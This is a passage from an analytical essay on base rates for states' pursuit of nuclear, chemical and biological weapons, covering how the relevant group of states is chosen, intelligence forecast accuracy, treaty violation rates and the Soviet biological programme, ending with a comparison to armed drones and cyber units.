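Researchers can identify the states able to make nuclear weapons by their enrichment and reprocessing plants, but chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent bottleneck. In 1968 the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, said that almost all countries might have access to them, since small laboratories and factories could make them cheaply. Burns's testimony in 1989 implied that only about 20 states could produce chemical agents in militarily significant quantities.

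These estimates differ so widely partly because they concern different weapons. In the late 1970s, Rhodesia's programme used ordinary industrial and farm chemicals to poison food and clothing meant for guerrillas, which nearly any government could do. Iraq's chemical programme required substantial industry, employing between 1,500 and 2,000 people from 1981 to 1991 and producing about 130,000 munitions. The Soviet biological programme had 65,000 employees at its peak. Poor Toulabi concludes that only the American and Soviet biological programmes were designed to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons and were large enough to do it. By that count, two states, or about 1% of all states, have tried to build a biological weapon of that kind.

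The numerator and the denominator should therefore refer to the same sort of weapon. Burns's figures do, since both concern militarily significant quantities. Five or six states out of about 20 means that 25% to 30% possessed chemical weapons in 1989. Using the newer dataset's 10 to 14 possessors would raise the share to between 50% and 70%, but some of those states may have had too small an industry to be among Burns's 20. His 20 also looks low. If it included all 14 possible possessors, it could include only six other states, but at least eight had substantial chemical industries and no chemical weapons of their own at the time: West Germany, Japan, Italy, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland.

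Without a proper list, an analyst can borrow measures of general industrial and scientific capacity from the nuclear literature. Stoll's 48 states are a better fit than they may seem, because his index mostly measured industry once he assumed that any country could buy uranium. Müller and Schmidt counted 83 economically capable states after 1968, and Fuhrmann and Tkach found 69 countries that had built a research reactor, a rough sign that the state could organise technical work. The next table divides the newer dataset's totals by each of these counts. For all states, it uses the 187 countries in the 2014 study's statistical sample.

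| Reference class | States | Chemical programme | Biological programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 187 | 11% | 6% |
| Economically capable after 1968 | 83 | at most 25% | at most 13% |
| Built a research reactor | 69 | at most 30% | at most 16% |
| Industrial capacity by 1992 | 48 | at most 42% | at most 21% |

The last three rows are upper bounds, because some states with programmes probably fall outside the class. Rhodesia and Myanmar are the most likely examples. North Korea is not on Stoll's list, so the bottom row leaves it out of both numerators. The enrichment and reprocessing states are not a fair sample of countries with a chemical industry, because more than half of them wanted a nuclear bomb. Using them as the class would give a rate of 17 of 32, or 53%, for chemical weapons.

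A reasonable starting estimate is that between a quarter and two-fifths of states with a substantial chemical industry have had a chemical weapons programme at some time since 1946. For biological weapons the range is roughly one in eight to one in five. Either range could be too low if the stricter dataset misses programmes. The chemical range is no higher than the nuclear share, which is 40% (Singh and Way's 19 nuclear programmes divided by Stoll's 48 states). If ease of manufacture mainly determined whether states seek a weapon, the chemical share should be well above the nuclear share.

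### When chemical programmes started

An estimate of the share of states with a programme today should be much lower than the share that ever had one. In the newer dataset, only five states, under 3% of the total, were still pursuing or holding chemical weapons in 2010: Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

New programmes had become rare well before then. The newer tables give dates for 11 states that began pursuing chemical weapons between 1946 and 2010. Two started in the 1950s, one in the 1960s, five in the 1970s and three in the 1980s, with Iran the last in 1985. These counts exclude Egypt's second attempt and the research that France continued after giving up its stockpile in 1988. Nuclear programmes also started most often in the 1970s.

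The 2014 study's statistical sample contains about 7,000 state-years in which a country could have begun a chemical programme. Eleven starts in 7,000 state-years is an annual rate of about 0.16%. Adding the four states whose starting dates are unknown would raise it to 0.21%, close to the 0.24% that Miller's data imply for nuclear weapons. The 30 starts after 1945 in the inclusive dataset give 0.43%. Over 30 years, the three chemical rates imply that a state has about a 5%, 6% or 12% chance of starting a programme. The highest figure depends heavily on the inclusive dataset's eleven entries dated 1988.

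### States that sought more than one kind of weapon

States that pursued nuclear weapons are much more likely than others to have had a chemical weapons programme. Of the 19 states that pursued nuclear weapons on Singh and Way's revised list, 15 (79%) have had a chemical programme since 1946 by the stricter dataset. The exceptions are Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and Taiwan. Only six of the other 168 or so states (less than 4%) have had one, and two of those, Syria and Yugoslavia, appear on other lists of nuclear programmes. All 11 states with a biological programme also had a chemical one.

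Some of this overlap may arise because investigators look more closely at everything else a government does when they suspect it of wanting a nuclear bomb. The overlap also does not show which programmes came first. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had chemical weapons before they had nuclear ones.

Horowitz and Narang conclude from a statistical analysis that states pursuing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons are generally more likely to pursue the other kinds too, but that they become less interested in the others once they have a nuclear bomb. In their simplest model, a state pursuing nuclear weapons was about eight times as likely as others to begin pursuing chemical weapons in a given year, while a state that already had nuclear weapons had almost no chance of doing so.

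Poor Toulabi has a simpler explanation for the second result. In the 2014 data, every nuclear power already had chemical weapons when it acquired nuclear ones, so none could start pursuing chemical weapons afterwards. He also found that the file used for the statistics did not match the published tables. Seven countries had different dates and another seven programmes were missing. When he reran the analysis with the published dates, the link between pursuing biological weapons and later pursuing nuclear ones was no longer statistically significant. In his own data, neither pursuing nor possessing nuclear weapons had a statistically significant effect on whether a state began a chemical or biological programme. But with so few programme starts, the analysis could easily miss a real effect, and the overlap between the lists suggests that the same states tend to want several kinds of weapon,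 even if one programme doesn't cause the next.

The motives for pursuing nuclear weapons and for pursuing chemical or biological weapons may still differ. Using data from 1945 to 2000, Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Pursues the Bomb?* that leaders educated in Western countries with nuclear weapons were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons once in office, but less likely to pursue chemical or biological ones. They suggest that such leaders learn to see a nuclear arsenal as useful and prestigious, but also learn a strong taboo against chemical and biological weapons. If they are right, an analyst who adjusts a nuclear base rate for the character of a government cannot assume that the same adjustment works for a chemical or biological one. For leaders educated in these countries, it would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

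## Nuclear forecasts and suspicions checked against what happened

Most public forecasts since 1945 have expected more states to build nuclear weapons than actually did, according to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a Brookings Institution survey. Yusuf compared six decades of predictions, from declassified American estimates and from experts writing in English, with the spread of the bomb. Independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. Every state that eventually built a bomb had been suspected by at least one forecaster, but forecasters often got the date wrong and also suspected many states that never built one. The survey is a narrative history, so it is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

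### Forecasts from 1960 to 1975

In February 1963 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within ten years. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. By 1973 only China and Israel of these eight had a weapon. South Africa got one in 1979 and India, by Jo and Gartzke's dates, in 1988, so half the list eventually built one. McNamara also rated how much each country wanted the bomb, and the two he rated highest, China (high) and Israel (moderate to high), were the first to build it. He rated West Germany's motivation as moderate and that of the other five as low or unclear.

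Kennedy left out the ratings when he spoke to the press a month later. According to Yusuf, he predicted that there could be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. By the end of 1979 there were three new ones, or four if India's 1974 explosion counts. Including the four states that already had the bomb in 1963, the total was at most eight.

The British writer Leonard Beaton made an even gloomier forecast in 1966. Four years earlier, he and John Maddox had argued that the right incentives could persuade capable states such as India, Sweden, Israel and Canada to go without the bomb. He changed his mind after China's test in 1964. He now thought that eight more states could get the bomb between 1975 and 1985 and that the total could reach 32 by 1995, though he allowed that arms control might change this. In 1995 eight states had nuclear weapons of their own.

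The next table compares four forecasts with Singh and Way's revised list of states that sought nuclear weapons. The National Planning Association, an American research group, published the earliest forecast.

| Forecast | States named | Sought a weapon after 1945 | Acquired one by the date given | Acquired one at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960: able to build within five years | 12 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
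| McNamara, 1963: within ten years | 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Beaton, 1966: by 1995 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| CIA, 1975: no date | 10 | 9 | none given | 2 |

The planning association worked from measures of industry and technology, and only a quarter of the countries it named ever sought a weapon. Yusuf thinks this reliance on technology explains much of the early pessimism. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to. His claim amounts to a base rate of 100% from four countries. It was doubtful even then, because Canada, by Beaton and Maddox's dating, had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had not done so. Relying on technology also led forecasters to miss some real programmes. Israel had been pursuing a weapon since 1958, by Singh and Way's dates, but the association left it out of all three of its tiers.

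The CIA's 1975 list, which was based on incentives as well as potential, looks much more accurate. Nine of its ten countries, all but Spain, are also on Singh and Way's list. But the CIA's list was only partly a forecast, because Pakistan, South Africa and Libya had already begun weapons efforts and Egypt's had ended the year before. The match may also be partly circular, since the lists of weapons programmes rely heavily on American sources. Only Pakistan and South Africa went on to build a weapon, so the CIA's list was a poor guide to which states would succeed.

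### Scoring the intelligence estimates

Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored 199 judgements that US intelligence agencies made about other countries' nuclear intentions in their joint National Intelligence Estimates between 1957 and 1966. Most looked ten years ahead. He counted a judgement as correct if analysts gave odds above 50% to something that happened, or below 50% to something that didn't. He left out another 54 because words such as "could" or "might" made them impossible to check.

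Nearly 80% of the judgements were correct. Readers can also use the percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* to calculate how many errors there were in each direction.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements scored | 43 | 156 |
| Analysts predicted proliferation | 32 (74%) | 51 (33%) |
| Proliferation occurred | 18 (42%) | 56 (36%) |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
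| Misses | 4 | 13 |

In the late 1950s analysts expected proliferation far more often than it occurred. From 1960 their expectations were close to the actual rate, and they missed cases more often than they raised false alarms. The 199 judgments are not independent, because many concern the same countries; West Germany and Japan were each judged 20 times. The early false alarms were also concentrated in a few countries. In the 1950s analysts wrongly judged at least twice that each of these seven countries intended to proliferate: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. All were industrial countries, and all but Sweden were American allies.

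The appendix uses the Brier score to compare analysts' forecasts with a base rate. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. For the countries identified as intelligence targets in 1958, analysts scored 0.520 in 1957–58, while forecasting the period's base rate every time would have scored 0.243. In 1960–66, analysts scored 0.065, compared with 0.230 for the base rate. The early analysts would have done better to ignore what they knew about each country, but by 1960–66 such knowledge made forecasts much more accurate than the base rate. Nobody could have used these exact base rates at the time, because they are calculated from the outcomes.

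Miller credits the improvement to learning from early failures. Accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority only after that, so his attention doesn't explain the rise. New spy satellites don't explain it either, because they were mostly used to watch countries other than those where the forecasts improved. A similar estimate from 1974 was 89% correct. Kennedy gave his alarming figure in 1963, but his agencies' judgements that year were about 85% correct, so presidential warnings are a poor record of what analysts believed.

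Alexander Montgomery examined how well American analysts judged the progress of suspected nuclear weapons programmes in 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. By 2010 he had found that the United States overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of the 16 cases, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*. An early version of the research, *Misunderestimation* (2006), had already called the record uneven, and Montgomery published a later version with Adam Mount in 2014. The sample includes only suspected programmes, so it does not show how often analysts correctly dismissed the idea of a programme.

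Montgomery thinks many of the mistakes arose because existing policy distorted the analysts' conclusions. His main example is the American warnings about a secret North Korean enrichment programme, which grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened. He considered them dubious in 2010, but that November North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges. The plant weakens the case for calling the warning an overestimate, though it doesn't establish what existed in 2002. Scores for past forecasts, like the lists of programmes, can change as new evidence appears.

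*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* examined American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It found that analysts tended to exaggerate only when they expected an arms race. In July 1965, for example, after China's nuclear test, British analysts overstated how quickly India could build a bomb. In 1969 they thought India unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years, but India authorised work on a nuclear device in 1972 and exploded it in 1974. A country's attitude to the NPT was a useful clue to its intentions, but more information about intentions did not by itself make assessments more accurate.

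### Programmes that analysts missed or underrated

The first serious error was to underestimate how quickly the Soviet Union would build a bomb. In 1948 American intelligence put the most probable date at mid-1953 and repeated that date in a report issued five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to take 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought it would never succeed.

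In 1957 American analysts thought that neither China nor Israel could make even one weapon within ten years without major foreign help. China tested a bomb seven years later, and Israel had one after nine years by Jo and Gartzke's dates, or twelve by Singh and Way's. By 1960 the analysts expected China to test between 1962 and 1964, although a 1962 estimate suggested a delay. They also expected the bomb to use plutonium. In 1963 the CIA thought China was unlikely to have highly enriched uranium ready before 1968 or 1969, but the bomb China tested in 1964 used it. An official review in January 1961 examined why American agencies had failed to detect Israel's weapons programme in time.

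Analysts made a similar mistake about the route to a bomb in Iraq. The CIA expected Iraq to need another large reactor and missed its turn to enrichment. Singh and Way date Iraq's pursuit of a weapon from 1982. According to Alex Wellerstein's article in the Encyclopedia of Military Science, *Proliferation, Nuclear*, Iraq kept a large programme hidden until just before the Gulf War. It belonged to the NPT throughout and misled the international inspectors who visited its declared sites. The programme therefore ran for about eight years without outsiders recognising its scale, and it ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

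The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after concluding that it had unconventional weapons, but the war revealed none (Arnold and Mauroni 2026, *Possible Is Not Plausible*). Iraq had kept its position unclear to deter Iran, and *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* says this probably influenced the American assessments.

Analysts who fear missing another weapons programme have a reason to lean towards alarm. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how intelligence officers favoured the most plausible worst case because an underestimate could bring disaster. A 1957 estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four. Assuming the worst may be sensible for a government deciding how to protect itself, but a researcher estimating how often states pursue weapons should not treat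 a worst case as a best guess. The habit may be more general, since Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that security officials were overconfident and prone to false positives.

### How many hidden programmes would change the rates

If Iraq could hide a programme for eight years, other states may have had programmes that were never discovered. How much these would change a base rate depends on the size of the reference class. The table shows rates recalculated with hypothetical programmes added. The original rates come from Singh and Way's list, except in the third row, which uses Jo and Gartzke's dates.

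| Rate | Recorded | Hidden programmes added | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states that ever sought a weapon | 19 of 192 (10%) | 10 | 15% |
| States with an ENR plant that ever sought one | 19 of 32 (59%) | 5 | 75% |
| Years in which capable states without a bomb were seeking one, to 2002 | 174 of 543 (32%) | 4, lasting eleven years each | 40% |
| Capable states without a bomb seeking one in 2012 | 1 of 9 (11%) | 1 | 22% |

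Doubling the share for all states would take 19 undiscovered programmes, as many as scholars have found since 1945. That seems very unlikely, given how little new evidence changed Singh and Way's list. For states with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, five more programmes would have to come from the 13 states not already on the list. Those 13 include Sweden, Yugoslavia and Romania, whose activities are well documented but whose classification is disputed. Counting all three raises the share to 69% without any new discovery, while removing Argentina and Brazil lowers it to 53%. Disagreement about known cases can therefore change this group's share about as much as several undiscovered programmes would.

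The share of states seeking a weapon now is far less reliable than the historical share. A single undetected programme would double the 2012 figure, and recent programmes have had the least time to be discovered. If a state began one in 2018 and hid it for as long as Iraq did, it would be discovered only in 2026. A recorded current rate near zero is therefore best treated as a minimum.

### Whether the warnings prevented the outcome

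Low rates do not by themselves prove the forecasters wrong, because a warning can lead governments to prevent what it describes. Several of these warnings were also conditional. McNamara's memorandum compared the spread of nuclear weapons with and without a test ban, and the United States signed a partial ban later that year. In 2006 ElBaradei spoke of another 20 or 30 states that could make a bomb very quickly, but he was arguing for international control of enrichment and reprocessing to prevent this. Sagan shows that several commentators repeated the number as if that many states already had this ability. By McKinney's dates, only nine states without nuclear weapons had an enrichment or reprocessing plant in 2012.

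A forecast defeats itself only if the warning changes policy and the policy keeps some states from the bomb. Evidence that warnings changed policy is mixed. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* says that fear of an Indian bomb was a primary American motive for creating the NPT. India never joined the treaty and built a bomb, but the treaty may have restrained other states. However, a review published by the CIA found that policymakers often ignored or played down timely warnings, most clearly about Israel. Heisbourg, in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be*, similarly describes past nonproliferation policies as occasional and selective, though sometimes vigorous.

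There is better evidence that policy restrained particular states. American pressure helped keep Taiwan from getting the bomb, and West German leaders worried about how their allies, especially the United States, would react to a German weapon. Nicholas Miller judges American policy after 1980 a great success (Brown University, *Nicholas Miller*). Only North Korea has left the NPT, which fits this view. But the low number of withdrawals partly reflects who signed, since governments with no interest in nuclear weapons gave up little by joining.

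*Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a major reason nuclear weapons spread so slowly is that most governments saw them as a waste of money and talent. A 1960 American estimate named Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium as countries that could build a weapon but showed no interest in one. None of them built one, although Singh and Way record Australia as pursuing one from 1961. Yusuf attributes the lack of interest to trust in American protection through NATO. Five of the seven were members, and the alliance dates from 1949, so it could have limited the number of nuclear states even without the later forecasts.

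The timing of the forecasts also limits how much of their error policy can explain. Ten-year forecasts made in 1957 and early 1958 had expired before the NPT opened for signature in July 1968, so the treaty cannot explain those false alarms, although alliances might. By Singh and Way's dates, about a dozen states without nuclear weapons in 1963 had pursued them by the end of 1979. Even if all of them had succeeded, there would have been fewer new nuclear states than Kennedy's minimum of 15. For policy to explain the whole shortfall, it would have had to keep several other governments from ever starting a programme, as well as stopping the programmes already under way.

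A state that sought a weapon counts towards the base rate of pursuit even if outside pressure later made it stop. Ending a programme, as in Taiwan, lowers the share of states that acquire the bomb but not the share that ever tried. Only policies that discourage governments from starting can lower that share, and their successes are hard to identify because there is no programme to record. An analyst who applies the historical rate to a new case therefore assumes that alliances, inspections and the threat of sanctions will discourage new programmes about as well as they have in the past.

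## Weapons pursuit under treaty bans and without them

Between 3% and 5% of the states that renounced nuclear weapons by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have sought them while members. The shares are 2% to 3% for the Biological Weapons Convention and 1% to 3% for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many of these members lacked the means to build the banned weapons. Among NPT members that have run an enrichment or reprocessing plant, between a fifth and a third sought a bomb after joining.

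### Documented, admitted and alleged breaches

The NPT lets five members keep nuclear weapons, so only the other 185 or so can break the promise not to seek them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, names five that secretly tried to cheat: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria. The IAEA's governing board has found all five in breach of their inspection agreements. It made a similar finding about Romania in 1992, after the government that replaced Ceaușescu reported secret plutonium work under his rule.

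A finding of this kind concerns undeclared material or buildings and does not by itself show that the state wanted a bomb. The intent is clear for Libya, which admitted its weapons programme in 2003, and for North Korea, which tested a weapon in 2006. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, but in 2015 the IAEA concluded that it had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003. The agency's board declared Iran in breach again in June 2025, over undeclared material and poor cooperation, but did not find that a weapons programme was under way. In Syria, inspectors judged that a building Israel bombed in 2007 was very likely a reactor, but its military purpose remains an inference.

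Historical research adds three cases. Taiwan sought a weapon after ratifying the treaty in 1970. South Korea is a marginal case because its programme was close to its end when it ratified in 1975. Jo and Gartzke count Yugoslavia's Program A as a weapons programme, but Singh and Way count it only as exploration. These three cases bring the total to nine, though no more than six members were seeking a weapon at any one time.

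The Biological Weapons Convention has about 190 members, and three of them had offensive programmes that are now well documented. Russia admitted the Soviet programme in 1992. South Africa joined in 1975 and ran a programme in the 1980s, which its Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated publicly in 1998. Iraq became a full member in 1991 under the terms that ended the Gulf War, then denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. Iraq is a borderline case because it may have been hiding the remains of an old programme without continuing it. Poor Toulabi cites an American government report that dates the end of all Iraq's unconventional weapons programmes to about a decade before the 2003 invasion.

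Other charges rest only on US government claims. In its April 2025 compliance report, the State Department accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive biological programmes, and it has also raised concerns about China and Iran. Russia is already counted, so accepting every charge would raise the total to six.

A state that owns chemical weapons when it joins the Chemical Weapons Convention is not in breach, because the convention gives members time to declare and destroy their stocks. Two members clearly broke it. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, concluded that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined in 2013. In 2011 Libya's new government disclosed mustard agent that Gaddafi's officials had hidden since Libya joined in 2004. The United States has also accused Iran, Myanmar, Russia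 and Sudan of violations. Britain and other governments blame Russia for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the nerve agent but did not say who used it.

| Ban | Members bound by it | Well-documented breaches | With weaker cases added | Share of capable members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | about 185 | 6 (3%) | 9 (5%) | 21% to 33% |
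| Biological Weapons Convention | about 190 | 3 (2%) | 6 (3%) | at most 6% to 13% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | 2 (1%) | 6 (3%) | at most 4% to 13% |

For the NPT, the capable members are the 24 states in McKinney's table that ran an enrichment or reprocessing plant at some time and joined the treaty as states without nuclear weapons. They include five of the six well-documented violators and eight of the nine in the longer list. Syria, the exception in both, had a reactor but no such plant. For the other two conventions, the last column uses Stoll's 48 industrial states. Those figures are upper limits, because some of the accused, such as Myanmar and Sudan, are unlikely to be among the 48.

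Past accusations have a mixed record, so the weaker cases deserve partial weight. American officials were right about the Soviet Union but wrong about Libya's biological weapons. Poor Toulabi recounts that after Libya gave up its chemical and nuclear efforts in 2003, British and American experts found that the biological programme they had long suspected did not exist. If each of the three states accused of biological violations has an even chance of being guilty, the expected total is four or five violators, or a little over 2% of members.

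### Cheating and getting caught

These rates depend on both how often members cheat and how often someone catches them. The IAEA missed Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s because inspectors visited only the sites that Iraq declared. According to CSIS, Iraq had a complete weapon design and 36.3 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium when war ended the programme in 1991. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. After the war, the agency began to check that members' declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Even so, it largely missed the Syrian reactor.

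Better inspection should raise the recorded rate of cheating at first, even if members behave no worse than before. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, point out that anyone who judges the treaty by the absence of violators will see each discovery as a failure. They argue that exposing North Korea was a success, because the evidence gave the United Nations and individual governments grounds to act. It is reasonable to judge inspectors by what they detect, since they have no power to punish. But a government that fears a North Korean bomb also wants to prevent it, and the policy failed to do that.

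North Korea also shows why a count of treaty members should include states that have left. After the IAEA caught it hiding plutonium work, it announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal that June and completed it in January 2003, as Ford describes in an article on withdrawal from the treaty. A tally of current members would leave out the one violator that went on to build an arsenal. It would also support CSIS's statement that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That statement is correct, but a determined government can withdraw before producing weapons.

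### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union committed the largest known breach of any of the three treaties, violating the Biological Weapons Convention that it had helped to create. It was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, along with the United States and Britain. It was a full member when the convention came into force in March 1975, but its leaders had already decided to expand the programme that the convention required them to end.

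In the early 1970s the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Some of its staff did do this work, which gave the weapons scientists an innocent explanation for their fermenters and budgets. Military institutes also continued their own secret research. The scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and the whole programme employed about 65,000 people at its peak. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, engineers built a plant that could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax agent in wartime.

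The convention has no inspectorate, and the first strong evidence of a breach came from an accident. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government said in 1980 that it suspected a weapons plant, but the Soviet account convinced some Western scientists for years, partly because infected meat can cause such outbreaks. Researchers who visited in the early 1990s found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on the likely day of the release.

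Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Soviet officials went on denying the programme, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992 and ordered an end to it. That September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to biological sites. The current American accusation is hard to test because those visits stopped within a few years and Russia never opened its main military biological institutes to foreign inspectors.

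In a count of violators, the Soviet programme is one case among about 190 members, or 0.5%, and has the same weight as South Africa's much smaller effort. But Poor Toulabi counts only two programmes built to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons, the American and the Soviet. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before the convention existed, while the Soviet Union joined the convention and broke it. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the danger can be grave even when the share of violators is low. A government planning its defences has to multiply the chance of a breach by the harm it could do, and a base rate helps estimate only the chance.

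The Soviet case also shows that members can cheat without any breach being proven. No breach of the convention had been proven by early 1989, but the newer of the two datasets on chemical and biological weapons lists six states with an active biological programme in 1990, and three of them (the Soviet Union, South Africa and North Korea) were members. The convention had more than a hundred members at the time, so the true rate of cheating was still under 3%.

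### Whether bans lower the rate

A low rate of weapons pursuit among treaty members may reflect which governments chose to join rather than the treaty's effect. According to CSIS, pessimistic scholars such as Richard Betts argue that the NPT is a result of restraint, not its cause. The timing of several cases fits this view. Sweden's programme ended in 1969, just before it ratified the treaty. South Africa had dismantled its bombs by the time it signed, and Argentina and Brazil joined in 1995 and 1998, years after their disputed programmes ended. The three states that had enrichment or reprocessing plants and never joined, India, Israel and Pakistan, all built weapons.

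Selection can produce a large gap in pursuit rates between treaty members and non-members even if the treaty changes no state's behaviour. Suppose ten states out of a hundred want a bomb and will seek one whether or not they join. Six of them stay out of the treaty, along with 14 states that don't want a bomb. The other 80 states join, including the remaining four that want one. Then 30% of non-members (6 of 20) and 5% of members (4 of 80) are seeking a bomb, and membership appears to cut the rate to a sixth.

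Researchers cannot see which governments want a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes NPT members that never wanted one, members that did but joined under pressure and were then constrained, and members whose later leaders regretted a predecessor's signature. All three kinds have reason to present themselves as uninterested. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

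In a 2016 article, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, then compared members and non-members whose state-years were similar on this and other measures. According to CSIS, they estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

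These figures describe whether a state is pursuing a weapon in a given year, so they are closer to the share of states seeking a weapon at a given moment than to the rate at which states start programmes. Compounding them over several years would count the same programme repeatedly. Applied to the treaty's roughly 185 members without nuclear weapons, they imply that about two are seeking a bomb at any time, compared with about 12 if the same states were outside the treaty. This difference probably exaggerates the treaty's effect, because many members are small states with no nuclear industry that would not seek a bomb under any rules.

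The method is only as reliable as the measures used to match states, and no dataset records what leaders privately want. If governments that joined were less interested in a bomb than similar-looking governments that stayed out, that explains some of the sixfold difference, and the treaty's effect is smaller. But according to the paper's own checks, the hidden difference in interest would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

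The violators are evidence against explaining the treaty's record by selection alone. By Singh and Way's list, 11 of the 24 capable members sought a weapon at some time, six of them after joining. Some members therefore wanted a bomb when they joined or came to want one later. The treaty could plausibly have constrained other such governments in two ways. Inspections made secret work more likely to be discovered, which exposed a government to sanctions or attack. Membership also gave the operators of civilian nuclear plants a reason to press leaders to comply, since a breach could cut off their foreign fuel.

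Kaplow (2022), in *Compliance*, argues that each government is willing to keep its treaty promise only as long as other members keep theirs. Because a government cannot be sure that they are, its best evidence is the treaty's recent record. Further compliance is therefore more likely after years with few violations, while a run of violations makes cheating more likely. Kaplow finds support for this in Japan's internal debates about nuclear weapons and in statistical tests on members' weapons programmes. An earlier paper on treaty violations, Kaplow (2014), also reported strong support for the idea.

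If Kaplow is right, the low rate of weapons pursuit among treaty members is less secure than decades of compliance suggest. Most base-rate calculations treat each state's decision as independent, but on his account two or three successful violations would make other members more likely to follow. The past rate would then be a good guide in quiet years but a poor one after a major breach, when governments would most want to rely on it.

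NPT membership also increases the number of capable states. The treaty promises members access to civilian nuclear technology, and Kaplow finds that joining adds to their latent capability. With more capable members, the share seeking a weapon falls even if the number seeking one stays the same. More states could also build a bomb quickly if they changed their minds. Jeffrey Knopf, a professor of nonproliferation studies, writes in his review of Kaplow (2022) that the treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but that other governments have punished violators inconsistently.

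### Armed drones and military cyber units

No treaty bars states from owning armed drones or setting up military cyber units, and both have spread faster than any of the banned weapons. In 2010 only the United States, Britain and Israel were known to operate armed drones. By the end of 2019 about 18 other states had acquired them, many from China, which does not belong to the voluntary export control group that discourages such sales. These 21 states are about 11% of all states, which matches the share that has ever sought nuclear weapons, but they all obtained armed drones within about two decades, and most did so within one.

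States without armed drones acquired them at a rate of about 1.1% a year (eighteen acquisitions in nine years), compared with annual start rates of 0.24% for nuclear programmes and about 0.2% for chemical programmes in the stricter dataset. The gap in pursuit is probably larger, because the drone figure counts only states that succeeded in getting the weapon.

Military cyber units have spread further still. About 60 states had one by 2018, or nearly a third of all states. If almost all of them are among the 83 that Müller and Schmidt classed as economically capable, about 70% of those 83 had a cyber unit. At most 25% of the 83 have ever had a chemical weapons programme. But a cyber unit is weaker evidence of an effort to build weapons than a nerve agent plant is, because a government can create one by reassigning a few dozen specialists, and some units mainly defend the armed forces' own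 networks.

Capable states are also harder to identify for armed drones than for nuclear weapons. A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to make one, because nobody sells them, but it can buy armed drones with training and spare parts. The states capable of acquiring drones are therefore roughly those with the money and a willing supplier. That group grew quickly once China began exporting drones, and Turkish manufacturers have since enlarged it.

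### Why uptake differs

Legal weapons are easier to obtain. A government can order armed drones openly, advertise for cyber specialists and train with allies, while a state pursuing a weapon it has agreed to ban has to hide its suppliers, staff and budget. But legality cannot explain the whole gap. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but no general treaty banned making or keeping them until the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Even so, states rarely began chemical programmes, and the last dated start in the newer dataset, Iran's in 1985, came eight years before the convention opened for signature.

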